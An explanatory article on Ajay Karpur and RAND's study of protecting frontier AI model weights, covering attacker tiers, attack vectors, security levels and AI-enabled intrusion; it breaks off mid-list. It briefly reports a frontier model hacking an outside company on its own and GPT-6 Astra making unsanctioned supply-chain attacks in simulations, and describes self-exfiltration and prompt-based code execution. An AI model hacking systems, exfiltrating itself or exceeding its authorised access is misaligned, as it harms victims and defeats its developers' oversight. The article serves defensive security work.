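# Ajay Karpur on protecting frontier AI model weights from theft

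## Ajay Karpur's career and the case for protecting model weights

Ajay Karpur is an engineer and grantmaker who works on the security of advanced AI systems. He co-wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study that RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published in May 2024. The study covers how an attacker might steal a leading AI model and what a company would have to do to prevent it. Karpur wrote it jointly with Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott, so its arguments belong to the group and not to him in particular. In the introduction to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with Nevo, the editors write that this work set a security standard which many frontier AI companies now use. RAND is assessing its own study there, but the assessment explains why Karpur's name comes up in discussions of AI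 model theft.

### Career

Karpur graduated from Arizona State University in May 2016 with a degree in electrical engineering. Ellsworth reported in *Three Flinn Scholars launch startup Somatic Labs, release first wearable device* (2016) that Karpur had also done laboratory research in electrophysiology and computational neuroscience and had spent a year studying computer science in Singapore. He founded Somatic Labs in Phoenix with two friends, Shantanu Bala and Jake Rockland. Its product, Moment, was a screenless wristband that turned information into patterns of touch, so a wearer could feel who was calling or when to turn left. The founders aimed it first at people with visual impairments. In April 2017 the company won $100,000 in a university competition, and by then it had 230 pre-orders at $199 each, according to ASU Now's *Creators of wearable tech for visually impaired win ASU Innovation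 Open* (2017).

The main source for the rest of his career is Longview Philanthropy's *Ajay Karpur*, an undated staff biography. It mentions a hardware start-up, evidently Somatic Labs, where he was chief technology officer and whose customers included NASA and Fortune 500 companies. It also lists work on machine learning infrastructure for biotechnology at Amazon's "moonshot lab", biosecurity work at Coefficient Giving (the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy), and a period at RAND, where he helped build the AI security team and advised US government partners. The biography gives no dates for these jobs. He was working on the weights study by 2023, when he and four others published an interim version.

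Karpur's biography places his biosecurity work at Coefficient Giving and does not connect it with AI. A reader could reasonably guess that he did this work at RAND's Meselson Center, which produced the weights study and worked on biological threats as well as emerging technologies. However, no RAND biosecurity publication appears to name him as an author. The biography names the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology instead of the Meselson Center because RAND merged the Meselson Center into that new body in October 2025.

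Karpur is now an AI program officer at Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and recommends grants. He leads its grantmaking on AI security, which aims to prevent theft, sabotage and self-exfiltration, where an AI system copies its own weights out of the developer's control. This is broader than the 2024 study, which did not cover attacks that corrupt a model without stealing it. Longview lists a colleague, Will Hodgkins, as the lead on technical AI governance, which includes some of its information security funding. Karpur also sits on the board of Intelligence Security Laboratories, a Washington non-profit that develops infrastructure for high-security AI and compares its approach to avionics or reactor control.

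### What weights are and why someone would steal them

A large AI model is a neural network, which is made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next, and the units have numbers, called biases, that shift their output. Karpur and his co-authors count both kinds of number as weights. Training adjusts all these numbers until the model predicts well. Engineers choose the network's layout, called its architecture, before training begins.

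A model's weights are expensive to produce because they require computing power, data and accumulated technical improvements. The authors cite estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train (one GPU-year is a single AI chip running for a year), at a reported cost of $78 million, and that Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief who takes the weights gets the model without assembling the resources needed to build it from scratch.

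Using the file is cheap by comparison. The thief needs the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power for inference (producing answers). The study puts inference at under $0.005 per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. (The study also gives the price as roughly $0.0065 per word, but its own ratio of three words to four tokens implies that this should be per thousand words.) These figures are from 2024, but the argument depends on the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one, not on the exact prices. Still, prices this low come from operators that keep large numbers of chips in constant use. A small group would first have to find machines that can hold terabytes of weights, so a stolen frontier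 model is probably worth most to someone who already has a data centre.

A thief could also get around the developer's safeguards. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), companies with closed models often combine training interventions, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of their usage policies. The classifiers and enforcement depend on the company's servers, so they wouldn't apply to a stolen copy. The copy would keep the refusals it learned in training, but the thief could gradually remove them by training the model further. The company also couldn't see what the thief asked the model to do.

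Karpur and his co-authors argue that weights, besides being valuable, are easier to guard than the other things a rival might want. Weights take up terabytes, so copying them over a network takes time and leaves traces that a company can watch for. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many researchers need to know it. Much training data comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the company never had exclusive control of it. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights, since most staff and customers need only the model's answers. A company can therefore provide an interface that lets them use the model without giving them access to the weights. However, a commercial model has to be available online around the clock, so the company cannot simply store its weights offline.

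The last premise is that some future models will matter to national security. If weights were only intellectual property, a company could decide for itself how much to spend on guarding them. In VentureBeat's late 2023 article *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo called it plausible that models would matter this much within two years, for instance because they could be misused to develop biological weapons. In the same article, Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of the AI company Anthropic, said that he spent almost half his time protecting the one file with the weights, and that the company worried more about proliferation than about its intellectual property.

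Nevo's forecast has held up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with input from over 100 experts, that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In July 2026, Nevo told RAND that a frontier model had hacked an outside company on its own that week to achieve its goals.

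Karpur and his co-authors conclude from these premises that where the public would bear part of the damage, the private judgment of one company's security team is not enough to decide how much protection is needed, and outsiders need a shared vocabulary for discussing it. The study's five security levels, each matched to a tier of attacker, are meant to provide that vocabulary. Karpur and his co-authors also conclude that if AI advances quickly, adequate security will require much more investment than companies were on course to make in 2024, and that this investment had to start immediately.

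### Is the secret worth keeping?

One objection to protecting weights is that a thief could instead wait for a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download for free. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models at only several months, while *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates of 6 to 12 months. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat in 2023 that it was already "too late" to worry about leaking weights. On the current figures, stealing a model gives a thief a head start of perhaps a year at most. The warning in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" therefore looks too strong if it refers to general ability.

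A delay of some months can still be very valuable. Nevo expects that AI hacking abilities will favour attackers in the near term and that defenders will need time to catch up. If so, others can repair their systems while only the developer and its chosen users have the strongest model. An average lag is also a poor guide to when open models will gain any particular dangerous ability, which might happen sooner or later than the average suggests. But if they do gain it, and their makers publish the weights anyway, guarding the closed models will only have delayed the harm. Karpur and his co-authors accept part of this. They exclude published models from their scope, since there is no value in securing one copy of something anyone can download, and say that the decision to publish should depend on whether the risks justify control. The case for weight security is therefore partly that it gains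 time, and how much time depends on what other developers choose to release.

Another objection is that a company's secret training methods may be worth as much as its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND paper by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, including Nevo and Bradley but not Karpur, takes up this problem. It defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of know-how that materially improves AI systems. Disclosing one could erode a technological lead and sometimes make dangerous abilities easier to reach. Insights are spread over source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a look at someone's screen. The paper adapts the weights framework to insights and finds 44 ways to attack them, compared with 38 for weights.

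Whether it is worse to lose a method or a model's weights depends on the thief. A state or a rival company with its own data centres can use a stolen method to train better models again and again. A criminal group that can't train models gains little from a method, but it could run a stolen model on some rented chips. The weights study says that code, data and architecture matter too. It focuses on weights partly because they are feasible to guard, which is a good reason to start there but does not show that weights are where a company has the most to lose. A developer could protect its weights extremely well and still lose its lead through its employees' conversations.

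### Leaks and thefts on record

Karpur and his co-authors count one publicly known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. They cite press reports about Meta's LLaMA, which leaked online in March 2023, and about a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The LLaMA leak probably did Meta little lasting harm, because the company itself published the weights of later Llama models.

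This short record is weak evidence that nobody else has tried to steal a frontier model's weights, or even that nobody else has succeeded. Many of the national security experts whom Karpur and his co-authors consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of never became public. The most capable intruders also typically remain inside a network for years before anyone notices.

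Developers can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer puts large numbers of questions to someone else's model and trains a new model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that six China-based firms had used distillation on an industrial scale to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The weights study covers "mimicry" as well as theft and lists distillation among its methods of attack. But securing the weights does little to stop a customer who only asks the model questions. If distillation helps rivals stay close behind the leaders, tighter control of weights will not by itself widen the gap.

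### How the authors reached their findings

Nevo, Lahav, Karpur, Alstott and Jason Matheny wrote the 2023 interim report. According to VentureBeat, it already contained the argument about the cost of training and identified 40 attack vectors, or distinct ways an attacker could reach or take the weights. Bar-On and Bradley joined as authors for the final version, and Matheny appears only in its acknowledgements. Five of the final six authors were at RAND, and Lahav was at Pattern Labs. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* now lists him as chief executive of Irregular. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work.

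Karpur and his co-authors relied mainly on interviews with 32 people:

- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at those companies
- 6 government national security staff who specialise in information security
- 6 prominent experts from the information security industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier AI organisations
- 2 experts on insider threats, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals the weights or helps a thief

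Eighteen of the 32 interviewees worked or had worked at the kind of organisation the study is about. They know how the systems run in practice, and may also have views about how much security is reasonable to ask of their employers. The small number of specialists in insider threats is a little surprising, since the interviewees broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

Alongside the interviews, the authors read academic papers, government guidance, commercial security reports and press coverage. They drew on existing frameworks, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but built their own categories so that readers outside the security industry could follow.

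The analysis had four steps. The authors first consulted experts and divided attack operations into five tiers by resources and skill. They then compiled the list of attack vectors. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported real cases that were not public.

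In the third step, the authors estimated how feasible each vector is for each tier of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Experts gave initial estimates, commented on drafts, and debated the scores at in-person workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the authors encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore what the authors call a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than averages. The authors rejected an expert's claim only when known cases contradicted it, for example if the expert called an attack impossible for a group that had already carried it out.

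Finally, the authors turned the scores into security levels. They assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against, which in practice meant a score above 1. They then adjusted these assignments over several rounds of consultation, without a strict formula, to account for how measures interact and for the need for a second defence when one fails. None of the four steps tested the defences against a live attack, so the levels rest on informed judgement, and the authors caution that not every expert they consulted supports every recommendation.

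## Who might steal model weights, and how

The defences a company needs depend on who is likely to attack it, whether a lone hobbyist trying leaked passwords or a foreign intelligence service. Karpur and his co-authors therefore sort attacks into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and starting position the attacker has.

### The five tiers

Each definition describes a reference team. A tier covers any operation that is roughly as capable as that team, or less so.

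| Tier and title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
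| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced security professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in fields such as hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
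| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state resources |

The titles are only examples of who might belong in a tier, and RAND gives the definition precedence where the two conflict. The tiers rank operations rather than groups, so skilled hackers who use the same crude attack on thousands of targets count as OC1, and an intelligence agency's routine work belongs in OC4 even if the agency could mount an OC5 operation. Karpur and his co-authors estimate that the leading cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

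Each tier includes the powers of all the tiers below it. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The ceilings exclude what an attacker already owns. An analyst might price a new way of breaking into the Chrome browser at $500,000, but a state that has already developed one can reuse it at very little cost. The study cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on all its cyber operations, which is less than the ceiling for a single OC5 operation.

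"Securing AI Model Weights" puts insiders and crime syndicates together in OC3 because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only in part. This grouping is the most awkward part of the scheme, since the two attackers have almost opposite strengths. A syndicate has tools and experience but starts outside the company, while a disgruntled researcher may have no hacking skill but already works with the weights. An insider acting alone can't do everything that an OC2 professional can, so the rule that each tier includes the ones below doesn't really hold for insiders. A company could also be well protected against one of these attackers and poorly protected against the other, so it seems better to assess the two separately than to ask whether the company is safe from "OC3".

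### Nine categories of attack

The study's 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. A real thief would probably combine several vectors, using one to get into the network and others to reach the weights from there.

Four categories, with 15 vectors between them, cover ordinary digital intrusion. One is running unauthorised code, in which an attacker exploits a software flaw. The flaw may be an old one that the company never patched or a zero-day, which the software's maker does not yet know about. Intruders used a zero-day in Internet Explorer to break into Google in an attack disclosed in 2010. Another category is compromising credentials, for example by tricking an employee into giving up a password. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, describes a recent case in which affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters started with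 one stolen developer token and controlled the victim's whole cloud environment about three hours later.

An attacker can also undermine the access control system so that it lets in unauthorized people. In 2023 Chinese hackers obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge login tokens for US government email accounts. The remaining digital category is bypassing the main security system. For example, a thief could steal a spare copy of the weights that an engineer left on a poorly guarded server.

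Five vectors are specific to AI. Three are flaws in the software that companies use to train and run models, tampering with that software before it reaches the company, and prompts that cause a system to run an attacker's code. Riley reports a related case in which Russian-speaking criminals planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment and obtained access keys for several model providers. The other two vectors are model extraction, where the attacker tries to work out the weights from the model's answers, and distillation.

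The study's category of nontrivial access to data or networks covers wiretaps, attacks on air-gapped networks (those with no outside connection) and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached the isolated network at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, probably on USB drives. Physical access is the largest category, with seven attack vectors that range from planting a small device to armed break-in and military takeover. Some of these attacks are cheap. The study mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a computer.

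Supply chain attacks reach the target through a company it relies on. Riley describes how hackers broke into hotel Wi-Fi vendors to target travellers. Anthropic links these hackers to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. The human intelligence category covers bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, and pressure on the organisation as a whole. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee who had taken payments from a Saudi official in return for users' private information.

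Karpur and his co-authors conclude that strong protection in one category does little for the others. They also expect that there are attack vectors they don't know about, especially ones available to states. They mostly assume a foreign government acting in secret. A company would have a much harder time protecting its weights if its own government were willing to use its powers against firms in its territory.

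### What the feasibility scores measure

For every vector, the study condenses the experts' opinions into a score from 1 to 5 for each tier. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 percent. A selection gives an idea of the range:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
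| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Discovering a single zero-day and using it | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large stock of zero-days on hand | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

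For these scores, the experts assumed that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available protection, equivalent to SL1, the lowest of the study's security levels. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, they assumed that the victim has that defence. A frontier AI company with better security should be harder to attack than the scores suggest. The experts also considered whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, which presumably helps explain why armed break-in gets only a 2 at OC4.

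An attack counts as a "success" if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief never gets them. If a theft needs three separate steps with a 70 percent chance each, all three succeed only about a third of the time. However, each score describes a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the odds. An attack with a 10 percent chance scores 1, which the study treats as likely infeasible, yet ten independent attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts on the same company are not independent, so this overstates the effect, but a company that many people want to rob still faces more risk than a score of 1 suggests.

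The number of attack vectors scoring above 1 rises from 10 for OC1 to 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is at OC3, partly because each score reflects whichever member of the tier is best at that attack. The OC3 column therefore combines the syndicate's tools with the insider's access, and few real attackers have both. At OC5, 20 of the 38 vectors get the top score.

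Going by the published scores, nine attack vectors appear to be out of reach for everyone below OC4. Karpur and his co-authors count eight in their text and "about a dozen" in their summary. The count of eight may leave out military takeover, the only one of the nine that still scores 1 for OC4. The others are deliberate backdoors in security products, model extraction, side-channel attacks, evading physical access controls, breaking into secure hardware, armed break-in, getting an agent hired and putting pressure on the organisation. Most of these require people on site or influence over an institution, so hacking skill alone would not be enough.

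The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. They also differed little on the four digital categories and on the danger from insiders. Their opinions varied widely on physical attacks, supply chains and human intelligence, and they were particularly divided on side-channel attacks and access to zero-days at scale. Most agreed that nobody could be very sure about AI-specific attacks. The scores are therefore least reliable for the most capable attackers, who matter most if a model is important to national security.

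### When AI supplies the skill

The tiers use headcount and money as a rough guide to skill. That was reasonable in 2024, when a complex intrusion needed experienced people, who were scarce, but it is less reasonable if an AI agent can do their work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested this with Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The models started with a connection to the network and no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Nobody had planted a route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and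 $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models' attacks would fit within the time and budget of an OC1 amateur.

This doesn't mean an amateur can now steal an AI company's model weights. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which the public can't do. Zorz lists other limits: no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models also only had to gain control, not move terabytes of data out undetected. In a separate evaluation on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest class.

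The safeguards may work only temporarily. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models, whose users can remove any safeguards, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that lag held, a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would be available to anyone in the first half of 2027. But AISI warned that the figure does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

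Real attacks also provide evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Riley's account, individual operators attacked dozens of victims in parallel and completed some breaches in two to three hours. A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, attacked about 50 organisations and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Another group targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. None of these intruders had access to Anthropic's strongest models.

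In the 2024 study, Karpur and his co-authors marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific ones, but neither of the zero-day vectors. If the students' zero-day findings were genuine, a small group came close to something that, according to the study, an OC3 operation had at most a 40 percent chance of achieving.

These cases don't show how common such attackers are. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gave no overall figures for misuse. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses were new and the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing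 ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. A week later, after the Zero Energy result, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the November one was about tools criminals already had, and the December one was about the best models in existence.

The tiers still largely apply when attackers use AI agents, because each definition compares an operation with what a reference team could do and does not require the attacker to employ such a team. If a student with AI agents can do what ten experienced professionals could do in several months, the student's operation is OC3. The examples of attackers in each tier are out of date, as is any estimate of how many OC3 attackers there are. A company that thought no major crime syndicate would target it can no longer rule out OC3 attacks.

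AI will probably close the gap with states more slowly. States use these tools too, as the Midnight Blizzard case suggests, and an AI agent can't give a criminal legal cover, a tapped cable or a spy in the building. States will keep their advantage mainly in physical access and human intelligence, the areas where the experts agreed least.

An AI agent that attacks from inside its developer's network has no obvious place in the scheme. It has an insider's access and may have a professional's skill, a combination that is rare among people. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The tiers are defined in terms of numbers of people, so a company that uses them has to consider this risk separately.

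### Distillation

Most of the attacks described so far require breaking in or already being inside. Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, requires only an account. The 2024 study gives it low scores of 2 for OC3 and OC4, and 3 even for OC5.

Those scores now look too low. On the day that eSecurity Planet reported the US agencies' warning about industrial-scale distillation by six China-based firms, Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude. A distillation campaign was also the only misuse in that report that involved Anthropic's most capable models. These firms also don't fit the tiers well. They may have no special talent for hacking, but they have the chips and engineers to train a model on what they collect, which matters more for this attack.

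Unlike a stolen model, a distilled model has its own weights, may reproduce only some of the original's abilities, and requires its maker to pay for training. Theft would be far more useful than distillation to a criminal group without a data centre. A rival AI developer might well prefer distillation because it is less risky than a break-in. To stop distillation, the target has to recognise the rival among its own customers.

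## The five security levels and what each requires

Nevo, Karpur and their co-authors define their five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by outcome. A system is at SL3, for example, if it would probably stop an OC3 operation. For each level, RAND also publishes a benchmark, a list of measures that the authors estimate to be the minimum. A company could adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to an insider because it set one up badly, while another company could reach SL3 with different measures.

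| Level | What the system should do | What the benchmark mainly adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Standard commercial security products | None specified |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Good practice throughout the company, with weights only on controlled servers | None specified |
| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Fewer people and interfaces in contact with the weights | 2 |
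| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Isolated storage and limits built into hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | Complete isolation, or a sealed device that holds the weights | 8 |

The claim for SL5 is more tentative than those for the other levels, which seems right because no company can test its defences against a billion-dollar state operation. Each level's benchmark includes all the requirements of the levels below it. *Securing AI Model Weights* considers five settings: training, research, the company's internal use of a model, public access over the internet, and copies run by another organisation on its own premises.

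### How a score becomes a defence

A defence first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the relevant attack. For example, side-channel attacks, which exploit physical traces, score 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for OC1 to OC5, so defences against them start at SL4. That level requires keeping machines that hold weights away from untrusted devices, out of view of windows and away from thin walls shared with untrusted spaces. Because the score rises to 3 for OC5, SL5 adds random noise and time delays on outside connections. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so the insider threat programme starts at SL3.

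The authors adjusted the results by hand, and some measures appear at lower levels than the rule implies. Direct physical access to sensitive systems scores 1 for both OC1 and OC2, yet the SL1 benchmark already includes guarded data centres, presumably because anyone who rents servers from a large cloud provider also gets the guards. The threshold is also fairly lax, since a strict reading would leave out a defence against an attack that works one time in six.

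### SL1 and SL2: ordinary security

SL1 reliably stops only the least capable attackers. A company at this level uses security products any competent firm can buy, such as antivirus software, a firewall, multi-factor login and encrypted cloud storage. It installs most software updates within two weeks and logs which accounts open the weights. Its security team may be a single person. *Securing AI Model Weights* advises companies at this stage not to build their own security tools, because doing so would probably create more flaws than it fixed.

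SL2 mostly requires a company to apply well-known security practices everywhere, without gaps. The company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. Staff need a physical security key to work with them, and the company searches its network for stray copies. Most later measures depend on this search, since a company can't guard a copy it doesn't know about. An outside firm also tests the defences, and the security team tests employees with fake phishing emails. The whole relevant development team may still have access to the weights, and the SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, whom the authors call one of the biggest risks at this level.

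### SL3: fewer ways to reach the weights

At SL3 the defender has to assume that the attacker has something unexpected, such as an employee's login, a zero-day or a better understanding of the system than its builders have. The main response is to remove ways of reaching the weights. Even authorised staff can no longer simply read the file. The benchmark suggests three alternatives:

- Staff use only functions that the security team has checked, for example one that takes text and returns the model's answer.
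- Staff run any code they like on a secure server, but the total output is capped, for instance at 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.
- Staff work freely with the weights in a room with no network connection, and may not bring in or take out any electronic device.

Checking functions is hard because one that looks harmless can still leak the model. If a function returns one requested weight, a short script could call it repeatedly until it had the whole model. The restrictions also make research harder, since many popular tools for debugging models or studying how they work internally need full access to the weights and so fail all three tests.

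The benchmark limits output-capped access to 100 people, access in the isolated room to 50, and the power to make copies to 20. The experts disagreed strongly about such numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the total number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted interfaces make the disagreement less important, because someone who can only query a model is much less dangerous than someone who can copy it.

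The insider programme includes background checks for all employees, screening every six months for those with sensitive access, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. The study cites US Department of Defense research on convicted employees who took data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour in almost 40 percent of cases. That supports training staff to report what they see, but it also suggests that colleagues often notice nothing, so the company still needs technical barriers.

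SL3 also introduces two independent security layers, each of which must hold even if the other fails completely. Testers attack them separately, and if either fails, the company treats the whole system as having failed. The requirement rises to four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5 because stronger attackers can use more zero-days.

### SL4: limits in hardware

In the benchmark for defending against states, the most critical protections no longer depend on software or general-purpose hardware. The weights sit on physically separate machines with a few defined connections to the outside. Special-purpose chips on those connections pass on requests to the model and can't run other code. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so a thief who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

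The benchmark also calls for a security team of about 100 people, including at least ten with hands-on experience of capable state attackers. The team should be able to veto product decisions, and the company should vet its investors. The authors suspect that standard cloud services can't meet the storage requirements.

One of the most important SL4 measures is confidential computing. Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to use it, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy it then. Confidential computing decrypts and processes the data inside a sealed part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. For model weights, the environment generates the decryption key and never releases it. It runs only code that the company has audited and signed, and it outputs only the model's answers.

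The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in 2024 the technology was immature on AI chips and did not protect against physical attacks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) then set out design principles and security risks. Much of the work evidently remained to be done in 2026, since the experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's tasks.

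### How much time an output limit buys

SL4 also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave, such as a deliberately slow cable. An intruder who takes over every computer inside still can't exceed that limit. The following calculation is only an illustration for a model whose weights take up one terabyte.

| Limit on output | Data out per year | Time to copy the full terabyte |
|---|---|---|
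| None, on a line of one gigabit per second | No cap | About 2 hours |
| 5 percent of the weights per year (SL4 example) | 50 GB | 20 years |
| 1 percent of the weights per year (SL3 example) | 10 GB | 100 years |
| 400 KB per hour (SL3 example for one server) | 3.5 GB | About 285 years |

A thief may not need the full terabyte. Models often still work well if each weight is rounded to 4 bits, which would shrink a model that uses 16 bits per weight to 250 GB. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and the authors warn that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. A quarter of the rounded copy is 62.5 GB, which would take 15 months to remove under the SL4 limit. The authors therefore advise companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. This lowers the SL4 limit to 5 GB a year, so removing the same partial copy would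 take over 12 years.

The limit must also apply to all users' combined output. The study suggests allowing approved researchers up to 50 accounts in total, each with 1 GB of output a month. A thief who controlled all 50 could remove the terabyte in 20 months, so for a model of this size those allowances far exceed the 1 percent cap.

The study describes a heated debate among the experts about output limits. Some thought the limits extremely useful, with almost no side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. Their usefulness may depend largely on what the model is for. At roughly four bytes per token, a limit of 50 GB a year allows about 400 tokens a second, which might be enough for a research group, but a popular chatbot needs far more. A company could run many isolated sites, each with its own allowance, but a thief who got into several could combine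 their output. The study also acknowledges that output limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

### SL5: isolation or a sealed device

The SL5 benchmark allows weights to be stored in two ways, one of which is on a completely isolated network. Up to 50 GB of data may leave that network each month. For a one-terabyte model, this is far more than SL4 allows over network connections, but several people must review and approve each transfer, and transfers should be rare.

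The other is a device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that banks and others use to store cryptographic keys. It uses a key on request but never reveals it. A version for AI would hold the weights, answer questions and allow some further training, but could not output the weights. The authors expect every model in public or internal use at SL5 to run on such devices, but in 2024 they knew of no such device. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance.

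The remaining requirements resemble those for protecting state secrets. Armed guards watch the site, nobody works with the system alone, and staff inspect the isolated machines about once a week for drill holes or swapped cables. All software comes from the company or an extremely reliable source. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection, since an attacker might threaten them. Engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to repair a service that breaks down.

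The experts largely agreed on the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL5 list is therefore better read as a reasoned proposal than as expert consensus.

### Priorities, time and outside help

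RAND names eight urgent priorities, none of which frontier AI companies had fully implemented in 2024:

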